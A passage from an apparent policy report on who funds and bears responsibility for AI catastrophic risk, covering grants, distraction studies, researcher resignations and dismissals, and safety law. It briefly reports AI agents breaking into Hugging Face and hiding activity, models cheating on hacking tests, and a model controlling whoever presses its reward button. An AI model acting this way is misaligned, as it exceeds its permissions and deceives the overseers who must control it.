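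A 1 in 20,000 chance is not negligible by everyday standards. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* observes that people routinely insure and protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks. A single donor's chance of making the difference is far smaller, about 1 in 20 billion for someone who gives $1,000 to the billion-dollar programme. *PASCAL'S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* argues that every unit of effort in a large project has a very small chance of making the difference, and that this is no reason to reject the project. That seems right, since one taxpayer's share of a flood barrier is also very unlikely to be decisive.

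The 1% figure has very little evidence behind it. Karnofsky discussed the arrival of transformative AI at length with technical advisers, and surveys give at least some support for a 5% chance of disaster, but the 1% is a guess about research that nobody has done yet. The true figure could even be negative, if the money made the danger worse. Raising the 10% to 50% would make the whole estimate five times larger without making that guess any more reliable.

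### Where the money went

These are some of the funder's main grants for work on AI:

| Recipient | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million over three years |
| MIRI | 2017 | $3.75 million over three years |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | $68 million over three years |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | More than $70 million over two years |
| Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research | 2026 | $160 million |

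Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) describes a grant to MIRI of $1.25 million a year. That roughly equalled MIRI's entire revenue in 2014. The grant came five years after Karnofsky had advised donors against supporting the organisation.

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder's commitments to technical safety research, security and building up the field grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. As of September 2026, it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to hire and plan, so it considers money more useful to them now than in two years.

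The funder is still limited mainly by staff time, and it sees more promising projects than people to carry them out. After a decade of grants the field is still short of people, which supports the 2015 argument that fields take a long time to grow. But the argument for waiting also had some merit, because much of today's research consists of testing capable agents, which nobody could have done in 2015.

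Decisions are faster too. The funder approved $10 million for an institute 12 days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who will start it. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. In 2016 Karnofsky wanted to gather a lot of advice before making major grants, because well-meant actions in this field could easily do harm. Speed is reasonable if advanced AI is close, but it means less checking of whether each grant will help, and the grants' helpfulness was always the weakest part of the case.

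Much more money may follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, warned that spending such sums well is hard.

### Whether early funders sped up the race

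The 2017 grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, has attracted the most criticism. It gave Karnofsky a seat on the board, and Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) says that most of the expected benefit came from this partnership. The funder argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that only studied the risks. The funder was right that OpenAI would be important, but that does not show that the board seat made OpenAI safer.

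Critics fear that OpenAI's success intensified competition and left everyone less time to prepare. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the endorsement of a safety-minded funder, Open Philanthropy, was more useful to OpenAI than the grant money. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

People at the two organisations also had close personal ties. Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, which helps outsiders judge the decision but does not make it independent.

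A reply in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* says it is a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI might not have existed without OpenPhil's grant. Sam Altman offered the seat as a friendly invitation and would not have minded a refusal. Karnofsky used it to encourage OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, though the reply concedes that one board member's effect is hard to establish.

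One commenter answered that even if OpenAI would not have failed without it, the grant could have done harm just by giving OpenAI more money or a stronger position with other investors. Karnofsky himself has said that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. He thinks OpenAI also did good things and set some important precedents.

The money probably made little difference to the pace of AI, since $30 million was 3% of the billion dollars other funders had already committed. The endorsement could have mattered more if it helped OpenAI recruit people who worried about safety, but nobody has measured that. Anthropic is better evidence for the general charge, because it is competing to build AI and is run by Amodei, who had advised the funder on AI's dangers.

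The foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, Coefficient Giving's main donors, also holds shares in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* describes a blogger's claim that these shares compromise METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models and receives support from Coefficient Giving. Protos did not check the claim. Forbes put the holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, which could have been worth over $7 billion in May.

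Moskovitz answers that the shares bring him no personal benefit, and Berger says they did not go to Coefficient Giving itself. METR refuses money from AI companies, though the companies give it substantial free use of their models. None of this suggests that METR's findings are wrong. But a foundation that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well, so it would be better if evaluators had other large supporters.

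### Dependence on one movement

In 2016 Karnofsky noted that most organisations devoted to reducing AI risk had ties to effective altruism, and that few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. People who share friends, funders and assumptions may overlook the same things. If one large funder rejects a researcher's proposal, the researcher may also have no other source of funding.

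Open Philanthropy tried to involve outsiders. It helped fund the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants only because a panel of technical experts chose the winners. Other donors now contribute. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* compares several of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research group's supporters.

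The dependence has eased but not ended. According to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. So about four fifths still came from Good Ventures, one couple's foundation.

### Present harms

Many critics worry that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords has given a similar warning, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That article adds that rich countries' priorities may harm people in poorer countries, and mentions disinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's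 language models.

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people, made a fuller case in 2025 in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because people then debate how to control it and neglect whether anyone should build it. They also object to multiplying guesses by enormous numbers of future people, because this can make any present injustice look trivial.

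In their view, this way of thinking also favours dangers that are easy to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracies until governments can no longer cooperate against a catastrophe, but that risk gets far less attention than misaligned AI. Technology companies can fund research on distant risks without threatening their present business.

The point about future people is good, but it does not affect the estimate of 400,000 lives, which counts only people alive today. The complaint about false precision applies to that estimate, especially the 1%. It is less clear that concern about catastrophe costs companies nothing, since OpenAI paused a release in September over safety concerns.

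The charge of distraction is true only if talk of catastrophe causes people to neglect present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions this link. Critics say that such talk creates hype and attracts investment, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. It drew in investors, and the rapid development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. Even if the talk did attract investment, critics would still have to show that the investment led to the neglect.

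### Testing for distraction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 participants in the United States.

The researchers assigned people to groups that read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated various outcomes on measures such as how likely they were within ten years and how much they would matter. If reading about catastrophic risks distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does.

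| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, out of 5 | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them, out of 5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood, out of 10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, out of 10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, out of 10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, out of 10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

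A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they tested many hypotheses. By the usual standard of 0.05, the only clear effect on concern about immediate harms was an increase. The one result that suggests distraction, a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly misses that standard. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each person to rate every outcome instead of one chosen at random.

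The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five. Even so, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones. According to the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the charge, that a few alarming headlines make people forget about bias or job losses. It cannot show what years of such coverage would do. The survey also let participants be very worried about everything at once, whereas institutions have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

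Campaigners may also have practical reasons to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about harms to jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested such messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, alarm about extinction is less likely to crowd out other concerns among the public than among officials and donors.

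The evidence from donors is mixed. Coefficient Giving increased its AI spending this year and also raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Its work on AI has therefore not forced it to cut its giving to the poor. Within AI, however, Karnofsky chose in 2016 to focus less on unemployment and inequality, which he thought would develop more gradually and were less neglected. Work on those problems lost little funding if the money would otherwise have gone to pandemics or malaria.

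The trade-off is probably sharper in a parliament or a regulator's office, where a small staff may have time for only one AI bill a year. Researchers could test this by comparing how much time and money such bodies spent on discrimination, fraud and working conditions before and after they took up catastrophic risk.

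## What responsibility AI researchers have

The people who build AI are the obvious candidates to do the work on AI risk that donors and governments pay for. Whether they are the right people depends on what makes someone responsible for a risk.

### Five grounds for responsibility

Imagine a factory that leaks poison into a river. The owner caused the leak, the chemist understands the poison, and the foreman can close the valve. An inspector can order him to close it, and a doctor downstream has no profits to protect when she warns the town. All five have some responsibility, each on a different ground. The same grounds apply to AI:

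| Ground | Who has it | What they often lack |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the risk | Researchers and executives at frontier developers, and their investors | Independence |
| Understanding it | Researchers, on how the systems work; economists, lawyers and others, on how people will use them | Authority |
| Being able to reduce it | Safety researchers with access to the models; executives who can stop a training run | Independence |
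| Having authority | Company boards, legislators and regulators | Technical understanding |
| Being independent of the profit | Academics, nonprofits and journalists | Access to the models |

A researcher who trains models helps cause the risk and understands a good deal about it, but can't order the company to stop. The chief executive can, but would lose money. A legislator could stop every company in the country, but may have no staff who can check a safety report.

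Technical understanding also covers only part of the problem, as Dietterich argued with his comparison to the developers of jet engines. Some of the people best able to reduce the risk may not work on AI. Normal Tech's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* argues that AI mainly amplifies existing dangers, such as pandemics and cyberattacks, which governments have long failed to prepare for. If that is right, a health ministry could do more about AI-assisted bioterrorism than an AI developer's safety team.

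How researchers should act also depends on why they are responsible. Those who help cause a risk should take precautions or stop, while those who only understand it can at least warn the people with authority.

### Early warnings

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) described a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener doubted that people would understand such a machine in time, because they might not work out what it was doing until it had finished.

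Being able to switch a machine off is little help to someone who doesn't know when to do it. In another of Wiener's examples, a factory programmed for maximum output makes so many bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener concluded that scientists must use all their imagination to work out where their inventions might lead. But he also thought that science develops too slowly for any one scientist to see more than a small part of it, which is a good reason to share the job. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, which he expected within a few decades.

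### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

In June 1972 ten men met at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss threats to humanity from machine intelligence. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from archives. Donald Michie organised it and gave the participants the questionnaire he later used for his poll of 67 computer scientists. Nine of the ten came from universities or technology companies. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a bank director with a personal interest in the subject.

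The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the meeting and hosted it at its conference centre after almost two years of correspondence with Michie. During that time the meeting's title changed from the "social responsibility" of people working on machine intelligence to the "social implications" of their research. The centre's director thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

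The participants listed dangers similar to those discussed today. They feared that people would lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, and lose control of systems too complex to understand. They also expected AI to help "political megalomaniacs" and feared cut-throat international competition. Their proposed remedies included controlling access to large databases and writing programs that could understand other programs.

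John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought it was too early for such speculation. He had told Michie that machines could probably become more intelligent than people in every way, but that this might take five years or 500. He expected a machine to want freedom or power only if someone deliberately programmed it to. He thought people would instead ask it how to reach their goals, and would better understand the consequences of their choices. He therefore believed policy could wait until researchers knew enough to build such a machine.

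If the machine might be only five years away, however, waiting leaves very little time to make policy. McCarthy also made an exception for systems that improved themselves in ways people did not understand, which he thought could be dangerous. For example, a machine built to get its designer to press a reward button might control him if that were easier than pleasing him. McCarthy thought this kind of work was still too primitive to be a threat, and he expected researchers to succeed by first understanding intelligence and then programming it. Today's developers train systems with data and rewards, which is much closer to the approach that worried him.

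The group signed a conclusion saying that computing already had increasingly important social consequences, but that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. The conclusion didn't commit anyone to act. Powell argues that calling it "too early" was disingenuous, since the participants had just spent the meeting making forecasts. She attributes the claim partly to fears about funding. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill was finishing a government-backed report that criticised Michie's field, and Michie's agenda grew to include the benefits of AI as well as its dangers.

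The timing fits Powell's explanation for Michie, but she found no document in which Michie gives that reason. The explanation fits McCarthy less well, because he had a sincere, if mistaken, argument for waiting.

Michie tried hardest to continue. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, although Balfour had warned him that the others showed little interest. He then tried to hold another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and failed each time for lack of money and participants. The foundation's support had got busy researchers to discuss the dangers for a few days, but they had no reason to make such discussion part of their jobs.

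### Weizenbaum's refusal

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought researchers should refuse to do some kinds of work. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed when some psychiatrists took it as a step towards automated therapy. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that computers should not replace people in roles that require respect, understanding and love, even if computers could do the job. He also questioned research on speech recognition, which he feared governments would use to monitor telephone calls.

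McCarthy's plan to decide later how to use advanced AI assumes that people will still be free to decide once it exists. Weizenbaum wanted researchers to consider how it would be used before they built it. He rejected the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway, and called technological inevitability a myth that quiets the conscience. Michie dismissed Weizenbaum's book as demagogy because he believed that knowledge and technology did more good than harm.

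Researchers can't rely on refusal to prevent advanced AI, because a few willing colleagues are enough to build it. Refusal works best when most of a profession agrees, as when biologists halted some of their DNA research in the 1970s, but AI researchers have never agreed that widely.

### Mainstream researchers or dedicated institutes

Good's association never became a large professional body, but small institutes eventually took up the subject. MIRI began in 2000, and its founders wanted to speed up AI before they came to see it as a danger. The Future of Humanity Institute followed in 2005. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge.

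Eric Horvitz started Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence in 2014 to continue the work of his AAAI panel. The study asks a panel of mostly mainstream experts to assess AI's effects on society every five years for at least a century, rather than employing people full time to study catastrophe. In 2016, the first panel found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind.

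Mainstream researchers know the technology best, and their colleagues listen to them. They can also change how people build AI, which an outside philosopher can't. But they have other jobs, and a panel that reports every five years could miss a lot when AI's abilities change within months.

People at a dedicated institute can spend years on a question that leads to no product or publication. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* at the Future of Humanity Institute. But such institutes are fragile. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed in 2024. MIRI largely gave up technical research for public campaigning because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time.

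The institutes noticed the problem earlier, but mainstream researchers have since done more of the technical work, so a funder in 2015 had good reason to support both. The choice is harder now because the most capable models belong to companies. An institute can study them closely only if the companies allow it, and a researcher who wants to work on them every day usually has to take a job at one of those companies.

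### The July letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the prospect of AI doing AI research. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to control the pace of that research. They said every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their views differed. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who has since left, wanted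 developers to start designing such tools themselves before the government got involved.

The blogger Zvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, later counted 1,386 signatures and guessed that this was 8–10% of all frontier developers' employees. That would mean a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 employees. Some of those who didn't sign may have disagreed with the letter, and others may never have considered it or may have worried about their careers.

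Signing the letter was probably not very risky, since OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the idea of pacing (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The letter is good evidence that some people at the top of these companies are concerned, but its signatories did not promise to stop doing anything.

### Coxon's resignation and Bengio's appeal

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years working there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not really understood what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had understood but believed they must win the race because nobody else would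 act responsibly.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of his shares. But Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was predicting what competition would make the company do, not reporting misconduct.

Some people suspect that such warnings are advertising for powerful products. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that several employees have risked a lot of money to speak freely. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere, but as Normal Tech points out, a sincere warning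 can still be wrong.

Earlier resignations had brought similar warnings. This time, key people still working at Anthropic publicly agreed, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). One was Evan Hubinger, who gave his estimate of more than 10% in response to Coxon. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He stayed at the company and considered the risk from present models low.

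In October, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He acknowledged that employees have far more information and resources than the public, and said there were real reasons to stay. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model.

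Bengio, who runs LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, also invited the people who left to join that kind of work. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it. Readers should know that he had an interest in hiring the people who left, though this does not make his argument wrong.

His account of his own career may be more useful than his advice. He says that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. Much of that work was academic, so the lack of a profit motive does not guarantee independent judgement, since a professor can have as much of a stake in a research programme as an employee has in a company.

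### OpenAI's dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The fullest account is The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Company investigators suspected the three of leaking secrets about the design of OpenAI's models to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The investigators asked to see the researchers' personal phones and found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages.

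Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Balesni had been campaigning for companies to avoid designs that would prevent people from reading a model's reasoning. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss this with Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first.

The two sides disagree about why OpenAI fired them:

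| | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| General reason | They had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | They had broken clear policies on sensitive information |
| Korbak | OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, which was his job | Signal, the messaging app he used, was not approved, but this was not the only reason |
| Wang | OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which she had asked it to remove and had opened by mistake | The access itself was not the problem |
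| Evidence | They received no written explanation and deny sharing secrets | The investigation found a further serious breach of trust |

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private and has never fired anyone for raising concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not described the further breach. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and a researcher can care about safety and still break a reasonable rule. But when the reasons stay secret, other employees have to guess which conversations could get them fired. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside organisations, which could happen even if OpenAI had a good reason for all three dismissals.

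Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that OpenAI fired two researchers in April 2024 over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says that the leak was a pretext and that he had angered the company by taking security concerns to its board.

### Staying or leaving

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes the dilemma his colleagues feel. If they leave, less conscientious people may replace them, but if they stay, they may take part in enormous harm.

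Whether a safety researcher does more good inside an AI company or outside it can depend on who would replace her. Suppose her work lowers the chance that her company causes a catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. If she leaves, the company will hire someone 80% as good, so her staying lowers the risk by only 1 in 500,000. If she could lower the risk by 1 in 200,000 at an outside evaluator, in a job that would otherwise stay empty, she would do two and a half times as much good there. But if the company could not replace her, she would do twice as much good by staying.

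The same reasoning suggests that a researcher who makes models more capable, as Coxon did, hardly slows the company by leaving, since it can hire somebody else. The main effect of his resignation was publicity. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman then called for a slower pace, although Altman had already suggested this in July. A second or third resignation might get much less attention.

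Weizenbaum would have objected to the whole calculation, because if the work is wrong, the fact that someone else would do it is no excuse. His objection applies more strongly to a person who trains more powerful models than to one who tests them for faults, but safety work can also help a company release its next product.

Employees can sometimes change a company without leaving it. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies listen to staff objections partly because they fear losing people and struggling to hire more. Employees who could credibly leave therefore have the most influence. Others join a company to shape its models directly. Joe Carlsmith, for example, left Open Philanthropy to work on Claude's character and principles (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). Research of that kind has improved models' behaviour, and much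 of it would be difficult without access to the models.

### Signs that inside influence is failing

OpenAI's record suggests that insiders can delay a release but not prevent it. The company paused its largest training run for a few weeks this year to improve security and run more tests. But according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), the company's safety testers then said they could not tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. In 2025 it had also changed its safety rules so that it could relax them if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

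OpenAI has also had trouble keeping the same people in charge of safety. In 2024 it disbanded the team working on how to control AI smarter than people. A second team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, then lost two leaders in less than a year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI said it had moved oversight to a committee. Not every departure was a protest, since the second leader chose to work on healthcare at the same company.

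Anthropic also lost Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research. He resigned in February and suggested that it was hard to let the organisation's values govern its actions, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*.

These cases probably make inside influence look weaker than it is, because researchers who resign in protest make the news and those who quietly persuade a manager to fix a fault usually don't. The public can't count those successes, so anyone who cites them as a reason to stay will have trouble showing how common they are.

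People who stay may also become reluctant to criticise. In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) argues that the AI safety community puts too much effort into winning companies' trust and too little into public pressure. Junior researchers hold back criticism because they want mentors and jobs at the companies. As Douglas understands it, Constellation, a shared workspace for safety organisations, withdrew MIRI's access because MIRI was too confrontational. If that is true, the pressure to stay on good terms with developers also affects people who do not work for them.

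The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why outside evaluators still need people inside the companies. METR needed OpenAI's records and someone like Korbak to explain them. Before the dismissals became public, Anthropic had agreed to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees' and to let employees share information with them, except in certain categories such as model design. The three researchers asked OpenAI to explain just as clearly how its employees may work with outsiders.

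## What companies, governments and international bodies must do

METR can study companies' models from the inside mostly because the companies agree to it. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now require frontier developers to take other precautions, at least on paper, and six companies have made further promises to the White House. The value of these duties depends on who checks that companies meet them and what happens if they don't.

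### Frameworks and promises

The frontier developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published their own safety frameworks before any law required them. In a safety framework, a company lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each and promises precautions if a model crosses one.

With GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI itself defined the "Critical" level for hacking, tested the model against it and decided what to do about the result. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company announced that it would release the model broadly but at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. That restriction may well have been right, but OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reasons to avoid both a scandal and a long delay.

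On 29 September, executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI). The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, and prevents them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
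- An internal team makes sure that this monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The third layer is the most important addition because it brings in outside auditors. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could both pass an audit after very different tests. The accord itself sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, and its text suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time".

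The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warns that this could cause trouble under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle by writing the standards into law or by explicitly allowing companies to cooperate on safety.

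### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made safety frameworks a legal requirement. Its strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a framework, follow it and explain any major change. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

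A company still decides most of what it promises in its framework, so it can limit what it must comply with by promising little. It can also change the framework if it publishes its reasons. In 2025, OpenAI decided to let itself relax its safeguards if a competitor released a risky system. California requires companies to explain this kind of change but does not forbid it.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. It covers injuries or deaths resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which California defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the law would have required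 a report only under the deception provision. Agents that tried to hide their activity may well qualify, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge that.

SB 53 also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An employee who took the same concern to METR or a journalist would probably not be protected. The law would therefore have helped only to a limited extent the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed, whose dispute with the company was partly about talking to outsiders.

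New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has similar requirements for frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. If a company identified an incident on the morning of 1 March, it would have to tell New York by 4 March and California by 16 March. New York's fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The other two states have no such requirement. An auditor can find out whether a company did what it promised, which the public can't learn from a published framework. Good auditors may be scarce at first, and California has passed laws to create a process for validating them.

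### The European Union

The EU's AI Act carries much larger penalties. It places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs in this class. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any systemic risks they find. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay.

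These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

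For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is about ten minutes' income. A 3% fine would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days' worth. A company might accept the first as a cost of doing business, but not the second. Bad publicity and lawsuits could add to the cost of a violation in the United States.

The Commission's power comes from its control of the European market, so it has less influence over a model that a company uses only in its own American offices. This gap is serious if the most dangerous models are the ones that companies use to build their successors. A threshold based on computing power can also miss a capable model if developers learn to train it with less computation, although the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

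### What government testers can do

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models for dangerous abilities by agreement with the developers, often before release. Neither institute can demand access to a model, order a company to fix it or block its release. When AISI found that every model it tested cheated on hacking exercises, no developer had to do anything about it.

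In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. It may be less voluntary in practice. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the U.S. government, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down. He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

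VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the leading models properly. But if his account is right, the public cannot see what may be the most powerful American check on AI. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA held back a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason, and a future administration could stop the reviews without the public noticing.

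The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to hand over documents. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation that began in the summer, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. That power could give legal force to some voluntary promises, because a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be deceiving its customers. However, the FTC's power over deception would be of little use against a company that described a dangerous model honestly.

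### What Washington may add

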